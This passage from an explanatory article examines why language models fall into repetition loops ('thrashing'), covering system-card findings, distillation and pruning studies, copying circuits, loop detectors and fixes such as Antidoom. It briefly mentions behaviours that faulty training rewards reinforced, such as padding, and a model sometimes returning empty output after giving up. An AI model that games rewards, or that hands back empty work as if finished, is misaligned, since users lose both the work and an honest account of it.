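Anthropic revised its explanation in the 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model also thrashed on tasks unrelated to answer keys, such as writing a variable name in code. It would try to write one name, produce another, notice the error, and fail again. Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, not just memorised answers.

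Thrashing on a variable name does not show that a trainer scored anything wrongly. A wrong answer key directly rewards the model for a particular number, but a variable name may become familiar because it occurs often in the model's training text. Rewards could still strengthen some such familiar sequences.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts and was around 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. It does not say why the rate fell. Correcting answer keys might have contributed, but the two models differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the faulty reward. In most cases Mythos Preview recovered and finished its task. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no items. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to be common outside training for either model.

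### Panic, frustration and welfare

Anthropic found that some of the features active during thrashing in Opus 4.6 were associated with emotions: one with panic and anxiety, one with embarrassed admissions of error, and one with frustration. None was specific to thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. If Mythos Preview thrashed at a rate of 0.01%, which was 70% lower than the rate for Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.6 thrashed at a rate of around 0.03%, and its panic feature was active more than ten times as often. The frustration feature was also active when the model was stuck on an integral and every method led it back to I = I.

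Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of calm and contentment did the reverse. Similar signs of frustration and desperation appeared during 847 attempts to use a broken tool. The representations follow the course of the struggle, but this does not show that they cause it, since any repeated failure might produce the same pattern.

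Because of these findings, Anthropic treats thrashing as a possible welfare problem, though it remains uncertain whether a model has welfare at all. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about the behaviour, one instance called it a candidate for "genuinely bad experience", reasoning that suffering would make sense in a system conflicted between knowing what is right and being unable to act on it. This argument rests on the structure of the situation, so it could be sound whoever makes it. The instance's answer is weak testimony about its own experience, however, because Anthropic had shown some of the interviewed instances drafts of the system card and describes such interviews as an imperfect way to learn about a model's perspective.

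### What later system cards measured

Anthropic later measured a wider range of behaviour. It sampled transcripts throughout the later stages of training for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and graded them for general frustration or anxiety, sustained uncertainty, and angry outbursts. Mythos 5 had more outbursts than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, which was more prone to anxious uncertainty. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic counted uncertainty as sustained if the model committed to an answer and then reversed itself at least ten times. Sustained uncertainty never appeared in more than 4% of transcripts for Opus 5, but it had appeared in more than 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8.

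Those rates are hundreds of times higher than the estimate for thrashing, but they include a different problem. In one transcript, Opus 5 changed its answer 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability question that could reasonably be read in two ways. It had an argument for each answer and could not choose between them. In the triangle problem, Opus 4.6 had already settled on 24 but could not reliably write it. Counting reversals would not distinguish the two transcripts, although only the triangle case suggests a memorised answer.

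Strong distress was much rarer, peaking at 0.2% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 0.4% for Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often during this stage of training than other recent models had.

A behaviour that training rewards should generally become more common during training, as padding did in the mathematics models and creature words did under the Nerdy reward. In Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, expressed frustration instead started high and declined. This suggests that the rewards discouraged it overall, although a few faulty problems could still have encouraged it. Anthropic said in June that it had fixed issues in its training process where it found them, but was still uncertain of the root cause.

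## Loops that begin with errors in learning

A model can loop even if its training never rewarded repetition. The best evidence comes from distilled models trained only to imitate a teacher model's text. Such a model has no reward to exploit, so if it loops far more often than its teacher, it has probably learned something incorrectly.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. An answer counted as looping if any string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. When the team lowered this threshold to ten tokens appearing ten times, nearly all the extra answers it caught were false alarms, such as an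 answer that needed to repeat a long formula.

All nine models looped at low temperatures. The table gives results at temperature zero for six of them, with each model's size in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Teacher | Answers that looped |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | none | 4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
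| Distilled Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, but OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more than seven times as often. Smaller students also looped more than larger ones, as one would expect if they learn less accurately. Size alone cannot explain the looping, though, because the largest distilled Qwen looped nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which is the same size.

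OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest. Two models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family instead looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text, so they had more chances to get stuck on problems they could solve. One of the two had also gone through a light round of reinforcement learning, but it looped about as often as the other (45% against 43%), so in that family the reinforcement learning neither caused the loops nor stopped them.

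These comparisons are between finished models, which differ in many ways. To find out how a learning error could lead to a loop, Pipis and colleagues analyzed a simple case mathematically and then trained small models on an artificial task.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time, and 30% of the time goes back to something it has already done. The right step is one of five candidates, and which one it is depends on details of the problem that the student cannot make out. The backward step is always the same, so it is easy to learn. Pipis and colleagues proved that if a student cannot tell n candidates apart, and the teacher steps back with probability p, the student that best fits the teacher's text has these probabilities:

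stepping back = p = 0.30

each candidate = (1 − p) / n = 0.70 / 5 = 0.14

The student still moves forward 70% of the time in total, but no single forward step is as likely as stepping back. Under greedy decoding it therefore steps back, returns to the same point and steps back again. The teacher would go forward every time under the same decoding.

The student cannot improve its score by being bolder. Training minimises a loss, which here is

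loss = −0.3 ln(q₀) − 0.7 × (average of ln q₁ to ln q₅)

where q₀ is the student's probability of stepping back and q₁ to q₅ are its probabilities for the candidates. A lower loss is better.

| Student | Stepping back | Candidates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges evenly | 30% | 14% each | 1.74 |
| Steps back less | 10% | 18% each | 1.89 |
| Bets on one candidate | 30% | 50% on one, 5% on each of the others | 2.14 |

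When p is 0.3, stepping back becomes the most likely choice once there are three indistinguishable candidates, because each gets only about 23%. With two candidates, each would get 35%, and a greedy student would move forward.

The coding agent that kept resending its install command could have learned to do so this way. Perhaps a retry followed 30% of the failed commands in its training examples, and a remedy suited to the error, such as a web search or a corrected spelling, followed the rest. If the agent could not tell which of five such remedies an error called for, a retry would be its most likely single response, even though most of the examples showed a different response.

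Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch to find their way around small maps. On each map, the start point leads to a junction with five separate paths out of it, one of which leads to the goal. The model reads the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the map's connections, and then has to write out a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each move had a 70% chance of going one step towards the goal and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. Jumping back is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the name of the start point, but choosing the right path at the junction is hard because the connections that lead to the goal are scattered through the list.

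A model with 85 million parameters failed to learn which path to take at the junction. Under greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal on 5.5% of new maps, compared with 20% for guessing a path at random. On maps with shorter paths, where the right choice is easier to learn, the same kind of model rarely looped and nearly always reached the goal.

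The team then weakened the learner instead of making the maps harder. On short-path maps, the usual 12-layer model never jumped back from the junction under greedy decoding. A two-layer model did so about 10 times per map, and a one-layer model about 53 times. The training walks favoured moving forward throughout and training used no reward, so imperfect learning was enough to produce these loops.

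The small models also gave jumping back too high a probability, which the proof does not predict. The probability was 30% in the training walks, but it averaged 36% for the two-layer model and 53% for the one-layer model, with every walk counted equally. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks overuse actions that are common and simple to learn, but they did not test this.

The evidence for this mechanism in real models is thinner. In one AIME problem, twelve letters are randomly paired into six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains a G. OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student model, counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly restated that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue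 it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for an idea that would advance the solution. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

This shows that the student gave useful steps much less probability than its teacher did, but not that the missing probability had spread over several steps the student could not tell apart, which is what the proof describes. The possible moves on a map can be listed, but in ordinary prose thousands of sentences might count as the same step, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure them all.

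### Making the same mistake again

In another example, the student does move forward but repeatedly goes wrong in the same place. The problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B worked out that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three to add up to 18. That would make the last digit zero, which isn't one of the available digits. The model noticed the contradiction, started again, and reached the same contradiction about five more times.

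Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern on maps with nothing hard to learn. In the new training walks, the teacher chose one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if the goal was not there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a 20% chance at every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were only a few percentage points off, but greedy decoding turns even a slight preference into the same choice every time.

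The model's favourite path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. A slight preference would do little harm if it changed at random between visits, because the model would try different paths and soon find the goal. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal on 44% of maps and went down its most-used path about 12 times on average. Its second favourite path was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never takes it. The model therefore cannot have been just copying its last move, as in choice stickiness, because part of its preference persisted for paths it had not chosen.

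A small change to the training walks removed these loops. The team lowered the probability of each path the teacher had already tried by 10 percentage points and divided the difference among the untried paths. Under greedy decoding, a model trained on these walks never took the same path twice and reached the goal every time. Developers distilling reasoning models could try something similar by choosing examples in which the teacher tries something new when it returns to an earlier decision.

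The small errors in this experiment do not quite match the divisibility problem, where the student was far behind its teacher. When the researchers cut the text at the first contradiction and sampled 50 continuations at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 and the student in 19. Another version of the map task, with ten paths, seems closer. The teacher takes the right path half the time and each of four wrong paths 12.5% of the time. Suppose the student cannot tell the paths apart until it has tried one and failed. It then recognises that path as one of the teacher's wrong turns and gives it a 12.5% probability. The other 87.5% is split among the nine paths that still look alike, at about 9.7% each. The failed path is now the most likely single choice, so a greedy student takes it again.

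This is only a possible explanation, but the trained model's behaviour fits it. The model went down its favourite path about 17 times per map on average and reached the goal on 15% of maps. On this explanation, each choice follows from what the model has learned about how its teacher behaves, though from outside it looks like perseveration because the model repeats the failed choice despite clear feedback.

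### Why a higher temperature breaks loops but leaves long answers

Raising the temperature gives less likely options a better chance. The software raises each option's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the student that steps back 30% of the time and gives each of five candidates 14%, this works out as follows:

| Temperature | Chance of stepping back | Average backward steps before moving forward |
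|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never moves forward |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |

At any temperature above zero, the student eventually escapes the loop. But the five candidates remain equally likely, so the student is guessing, and a forward step is right only a fifth of the time. On the hard maps, models at higher temperatures looped much less but still reached the goal only about as often as they would by chance.

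Guessing works better when the model has learned to recover from a wrong guess. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that sometimes took a wrong path first. At temperature 1 it reached the goal on 72% of hard maps, while a perfect learner would nearly always have succeeded within the same limit. Its walks averaged 67 steps, against 25 for a perfect learner. On the maps where the model's errors were small, its walks at temperature 1 took about 30 steps, as few as its teacher's. Temperature therefore works well as a remedy only when the learned probabilities are nearly right.

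The OpenThinker3 students fit this picture. They largely stopped looping at higher temperatures, but still wrote considerably longer answers than their teacher.

Temperature also interacts with the cut-off that most software uses to discard unlikely tokens before making its random pick, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that this can make a loop impossible to escape. With a 90% cut-off, the token that continues the loop is the only one left to pick if its probability is at least 90%, or about 82% if the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before discarding tokens. Without a cut-off, each step leaves some chance of escape. Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default cut-offs, so their results reflect the combined effect of temperature and cut-off.

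### Loops in damaged models

Tasks on maps are very different from real reasoning, and it is hard to retrain a large model with a deliberately worse ability to learn. Pruning, which removes some of a trained model's parameters to reduce the compute needed to run it, is a rough substitute. The pruned model is a worse approximation of what the original had learned, but the rewards it received in training are unchanged.

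In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several distilled reasoning models and tested them on mathematics problems that the intact models had solved. When they removed 60% of the weights in the main layers of distilled Qwen-7B instead of 50%, the share of answers that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

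The team also measured how likely the models were to repeat themselves. At points where the intact model had paused to reconsider in its text, typically with a word like "wait", they compared the probability of repeating the previous paragraph with that of moving on to new material. For the intact Qwen-7B, the opening of the new paragraph was typically about four million times as likely as the opening of the repeat. With 70% of the weights removed, it was about 150 times as likely. New material was still more likely at a typical point, but the margin was small enough that the model could plausibly repeat itself at some of the thousands of other points in a long answer.

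These results support the general claim that a poorer approximation produces loops, but they support the mechanism in the proof less clearly. Under that mechanism, the model's probability should spread over more options as the right step becomes harder to identify. This happened in OpenThinker3-7B but not in Qwen-7B. Qwen-7B's uncertainty hardly changed, while its preference shifted towards repetition. Many of the pruned models also failed to stop after finding the answer and looped instead. With 60% of Qwen-7B's weights removed, 41% of its unfinished answers on a standard set of mathematics problems already contained the correct result, usually in the first seventh of the text.

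Damage can have the same effect in much larger models. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, tested a 122-billion-parameter model with three quarters of its "experts" removed. Experts are sub-networks, only a few of which are active for each token. The reduced model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 44 of 120 programming problems. The full model, compressed to the same numerical precision, did this on none.

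Loops can also appear in a model before its developers apply any reward. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model looped on 15.7% of test prompts after a late phase of learning to predict text, and on 15.0% after learning to imitate worked examples. The company then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, using a looping answer as the worse one whenever there was one, and the rate fell to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning with an early penalty for repetition reduced it further, to 0.4%.

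### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Antidoom, a method that trains a model to avoid the token that sends it back into text it has already written. The developers run the model at low temperature on prompts that tend to make it loop, then find passages that repeat at least four times and identify the first token of the first repeat in each. They take up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that position and train the model to prefer them to the token that began the loop. The training objective keeps the model's other preferences close to what they were, and the developers stop training early to limit side effects.

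Under greedy decoding, the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.9% to 1%. The rate for an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. The LFM model's loops most often began with "the", "So" and "Alternatively", in that order.

Both models also scored better on tests of ability, although the training had taught them no new mathematics or programming. Liquid AI attributes its model's gain entirely to the reduction in loops. The model must therefore have already had workable continuations at the points where it looped, but ranked them too low. This matches the example of the student that gives five candidates 14% each. Raising the probability of all five above that of the backward step would make a greedy student move forward, without teaching it which candidate was right.

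Antidoom's success does not show how the bad ranking arose, because the same training would also work on a preference that came from a faulty reward, just as a penalty can suppress a loop whatever caused it. The result is, however, evidence against the idea that a looping model has no usable alternative to the loop.

Before the retraining, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less often. After the retraining, both models scored best close to greedy decoding and worse near temperature 1. Some of the benefit of high temperatures that developers had credited to exploring more ideas seems to have come from escaping loops.

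The method has since worked on larger models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, applied it to six of them, ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Averaged over the six models and three fairly low temperatures, the loop rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2%. The largest model had the lowest initial rate, 5.4%, which fell to 1.9%. These results partly address a limitation of the study by Pipis and colleagues, which included no model above 32 billion parameters. However, the Jais models started from other models that had already finished training, so a reward used in that earlier training could have contributed to their loops.

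Retraining a few tokens leaves other weaknesses in place. Liquid AI found that after a first round of Antidoom, new loops could start from different tokens, and that too much training could create more loops. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* (2026), the independent developer jiguack reduced a 9-billion-parameter model's loop rate on long answers only from 57.5% to 34.0%.

Sometimes a model loops because it lacks knowledge, which blocking the repetition cannot supply. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used a different repair, a small edit to a model's internals, to stop word-for-word repetition. After the edit, models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often corrected themselves endlessly on hard factual questions instead. One spent thousands of tokens going back over the title of a single television episode.

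### When imitation works like a reward

The argument from distillation depends on the student imitating text that its teacher wrote. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as their scores. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats these scores as an implicit reward. In the runs that went wrong, the student's answers grew longer and more repetitive while its scores kept rising. The teacher already scored such answers higher before training began, though it rarely wrote anything like them.

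Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, likewise found that the training objective implicitly favours long, repetitive answers. During training, the student's answers could suddenly become so long that most of them hit the length limit. Such a student may loop far more than its teacher because the training signal favoured repetition. A gap in looping between student and teacher is therefore good evidence of a learning error only when the student learned from text the teacher wrote, rather than from the teacher's scores on the student's own text.

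## Why a loop, once begun, sustains itself

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context (the text so far). Once a model has written a sentence twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and a third makes a fourth more likely still. This requires no further reward or learning, so a loop of a hundred repeats need not have a stronger original cause than a loop of three.

### A sentence that raises its own probability

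Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this feedback in a model with 750 million parameters. They compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested 3,000 sentences, including some from Wikipedia, some from books and some that were random strings of words, and repeated each one up to 100 times. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than before. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Even the random strings reinforced themselves, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were more likely at the start. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeat its own output.

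The height of the plateau strongly affects how long a loop lasts. If a model copies each token of a ten-token sentence with a probability of 90%, it repeats the whole sentence 35% of the time. At 99%, it repeats the sentence 90% of the time, and writes it an average of about nine more times before leaving the loop. Under greedy decoding, the model never leaves the loop as long as the copied token stays the most likely one.

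Only about 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103, the Wikipedia collection on which Xu and colleagues trained their model, repeat the sentence before, so the model can hardly have learned sentence loops by imitation. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned to copy whatever followed the same words the last time they appeared. This shortcut usually works because names and set phrases recur.

More training can reverse the feedback. Xu and colleagues trained the model further on sentences repeated many times, with an objective that aimed to halve each token's probability from one copy to the next. Afterwards, a sentence became less likely the more often it had appeared, and the share of duplicate sentences in greedy output fell from 14.5% to 2.9%. The model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. A model's training therefore determines whether earlier copies in the context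 make another copy more or less likely.

### Learning to copy from ordinary text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced the shortcut to ordinary repetition in the training data. They sorted text by how often its word pairs recurred, divided it into six parts and trained a model on each. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

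The six parts could have differed in other ways, so Li and colleagues also trained models on whole datasets while hiding repeated word sequences from the model's attention 60% of the time. On Wikitext-103, the share of word pairs in greedy output that repeated an earlier pair fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% in human text. Hiding words at random lowered it only to 38%. The model trained with repeats hidden was worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because it also copied less where copying would have helped.

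Increasing model size did not solve the problem, since a model with 66 billion parameters still repeated itself heavily. Training on instructions and answers helped only when the answers contained little repetition. Training on one dataset with little repetition cut the share of repeated word pairs in Llama 2's output from 48% to 15%, while training on a more repetitive one raised it to 54%.

Training data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave models two random tokens and repeatedly took the likeliest next token, showing them only the last two each time. The Pythia and GPT-Neo families learned from the same text, and most of the models tested in both ended up at a line break more often than at any other token. Pythia models then produced line breaks forever, while GPT-Neo models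 went on to other tokens, including one model that reached a line break from 54% of its starting points. Vera Zúñiga does not claim to know what causes the difference. The test is also far from normal use, and in related work, four of six models no longer settled on any single token once they could see the last 16 tokens.

### Copying circuits

Transformers copy with the help of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the simplest case with the sequence A B C A B. In an early layer, one head adds information to C's position showing that the previous token was B. When the model reaches the second B, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to find C and makes C more likely to come next. Larger models copy in more complicated ways.

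The same copying operation could keep a coding agent resending a failed install command. After two attempts, its context contains the command, an error, the command again and the same error again. The agent sent the command after the first error, so if it copies that pattern, the second error prompts it to send the command again rather than stop.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off parts of Llama-3.1-8B to see which ones it needed for recognising repetition. The model had to learn from ten examples to separate patterned sequences, such as X H X H, from random ones. Switching off the 3% of heads that attended most strongly to earlier copies lowered the share of patterned sequences it recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Switching off 250 late-layer neurons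 that become active when text repeats lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Switching off both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which enforce the repeat. But the heads and neurons could also contribute independently and still add up to more than 90 points. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found no strong alignment between the layers that contain such heads and those that contain such neurons in two of three models, which is another reason for caution.

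Copying heads may also become strongly active only after a loop has begun. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared identical loops that began in two ways. Either the model fell into the loop while continuing ordinary text, or the prompt already contained the looping passage twice. In the loops that began from ordinary text, two of the main copying heads became strongly active only once the passage had appeared about twice. Before then, the model was already confident about the looping text, with many heads each contributing a little. The two heads therefore probably did not start these loops. They were also not the only thing sustaining them, since their contribution later declined while the repetition continued. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise found that repetition in models of protein sequences involved activity spread across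 many neurons.

The best causal evidence comes from *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activation jumps when endless repetition begins and then stays high. Amplifying these features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in answers prone to it. The same features were active when the model repeated a question at the user's request, so simply training the model to suppress them could damage useful copying.

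Deng and colleagues instead used the features to produce bad examples. In each group of practice answers during reinforcement learning, they amplified repetition in one answer so that the model could learn to avoid it. Looping fell quickly to a very low level in all three models they tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced it only modestly, because loops seldom appeared in the practice answers. Looping can therefore survive reinforcement learning even if no reward ever favoured it.

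### Going in circles before the words repeat

Reasoning models can also return to the same idea in different words. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke this. Three of its seven tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method of successive approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers, path planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

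Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, where digits repeat, from statement loops, where sentences repeat. They capped calculations at 500 digits of precision so that a long but legitimate answer would not be mistaken for an endless one. The table shows how often six models from 2024 and 2025 looped.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
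| Distilled Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models. Duan and colleagues see no significant link with distillation, and one distilled 8-billion-parameter model produced statement loops on only 6% of problems. Still, distilled Qwen-32B produced them six times as often as QwQ-32B, which fits the earlier evidence that imperfect imitation causes loops. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the problems were chosen to trigger loops. Distilled Qwen-7B, for example, looped on 62% of LoopBench problems but on only 7% of competition mathematics problems.

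Duan and colleagues then examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each token to represent the text so far. When a loop began, the model abruptly started assigning a probability close to 1 to each next token. As the loop continued, its hidden state at a given word became nearly identical from one cycle to the next.

Some signs of a statement loop appeared before the text began to repeat. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In one model's loop, the sentences began cycling through the same clusters well before their wording repeated. By then the model had typically reached an impasse and was starting sentence after sentence with words such as "But" or "Wait".

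The model may have stayed in the loop because its attention concentrated on the very beginning of the text and the most recent 128 tokens, a pattern Duan and colleagues call V-shaped. Once the recent tokens were all repeats, the model was drawing mostly on repeats. But Duan and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention would stop the loop, so the pattern might also be a result of the repetition. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a failed book chapter in which attention swung between the current chapter and earlier material in time with the repeated phrases, rather than staying on recent text.

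To predict statement loops, Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which scores a hidden state by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. Once a loop was under way, such classifiers could tell it from normal reasoning more than 99% of the time. For an early warning, the researchers kept a running total of the scores:

S ← max(0, S + x − r)

Here x is the score of the latest sentence and r is the average score in normal reasoning. If r is −3 and three sentences score −2, −1 and 0, S rises from 0 to 1, then 3, then 6. An alarm sounds when S stays above a threshold for several sentences, so a single odd sentence does not set it off.

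Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers, so when loops are uncommon, most alarms would be false. For distilled Qwen-7B, the method caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal answers. If 50 answers in 1,000 were going to loop, it would catch 37 of them and raise 228 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

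### Can a model know that it is looping?

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a similar classifier to stop repetition that had already begun. They split each model's reasoning into paragraphs and counted a paragraph as "word salad" if it meant almost the same thing as an earlier one. On a set of difficult science questions, such paragraphs made up more than 55% of the tokens that three distilled models wrote.

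The classifier reads the hidden state at the blank line after each paragraph. For distilled Qwen-7B, it was correct about 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the test and the temperature. When the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row, the software cuts the text and adds a prompt that gives the model a limited number of tokens to finish. On the science questions under greedy decoding, this shortened the average answer from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, it reduced token use by 14% without reducing accuracy. Some answers started looping again after the intervention.

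Xie and colleagues write that a model caught in such a loop is unlikely to escape without help. This is truer of greedy decoding than of sampling. On simple arithmetic problems at a temperature of 0.6, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 78.2% when the software cut the text without adding the prompt. So on at least 11% of the problems, the model would have reached the right answer if the software had let it continue.

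They also call the models "self-aware", because a classifier can detect the loop from the hidden state while the model continues it. The hidden state does contain information about repetition, which is not very surprising, since the text it represents includes the repeated paragraphs. But researchers trained the classifier to extract that information, and the model's own later computations may not use it in the same way. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the model is aware of the loop.

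An experimenter can show that a model can act on such information only by changing the information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Xie and colleagues used their classifier only to flag loops from outside the model. The *Qwen-Scope* experiments did change the internal signal, and amplifying the features that indicated repetition produced more of it. In those models, the internal sign of a loop helped to continue the loop rather than stop it. Suitable training could reverse this effect, as it apparently did when Xu and colleagues taught their model to make repeated sentences less likely.

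A readable hidden state therefore falls well short of the awareness that compulsion in the stricter sense requires. The rescue prompt does show that the models could often still finish the task, since it restored accuracy to 89.7% on the arithmetic problems. Until that prompt was added, nothing in the text led them to do anything other than continue the loop.

### Agents whose actions narrow before they loop

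Agents that act through a computer's command line can show signs of a loop much earlier. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues tracked the entropy of each action, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over what it might do next:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

An agent that gives each of four commands a 25% chance has an entropy of 1.39. If it gives one command 97% and the others 1% each, its entropy is 0.17. In runs that ended in loops, entropy drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the first repeated action. The drift showed up in a statistical comparison of the agent's recent actions with those from runs that did not loop.

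The gradual decline contrasts with the sudden drop in entropy at the start of the LoopBench loops, although the two studies measured different things. An agent that knows which command it needs will also be nearly certain of it, so low entropy is not a fault in itself. Growing certainty is a warning sign when the agent gets no closer to finishing.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues tried two interventions. The first adapts the temperature but leaves the old commands in the context. The second replaces the history with a summary, which can remove the repeated text that the agent would otherwise copy.

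| Model | Loop rate without intervention | With adaptive temperature | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Changing the temperature prevented more loops than summarising did in both models, but Duan, Shieh and colleagues consider summarising the more principled method because it was more stable and better preserved the accuracy of strong models. A more random agent may leave a loop by choosing a bad command, whereas an agent given a summary can see what it has already tried.

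Most of the loops remained under either method. If copying from the context were all that sustained them, a clean summary should have removed nearly all of them. A summary might preserve the pattern, for example by recording that the agent is still trying to install the package. The agent may also have learned to prefer the failing command regardless of its recent history, much as an animal can repeat a choice whatever its value. Or it may have had no better option, and so would choose the same command again even from a fresh start.

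## Dopamine accounts of compulsion in people and animals

Dopamine theories of addiction explain repetition differently, as a fault in the learning process itself. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, and many researchers think brief bursts of it correct the brain's expectations about reward. In one influential theory, a drug triggers this correction chemically even when there is nothing to correct, so the brain keeps raising its estimate of the drug's value.

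### The reward prediction error

Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 point always follows. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, give the standard formula for the reward prediction error at each step:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives, V(now) is the learned value of the animal's current situation, V(next) is the value of the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. As in the simpler value rule for reversal learning, the learning rate α sets how far the error moves the value:

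V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The table shows what happens when α is 0.5 and there is no discounting.

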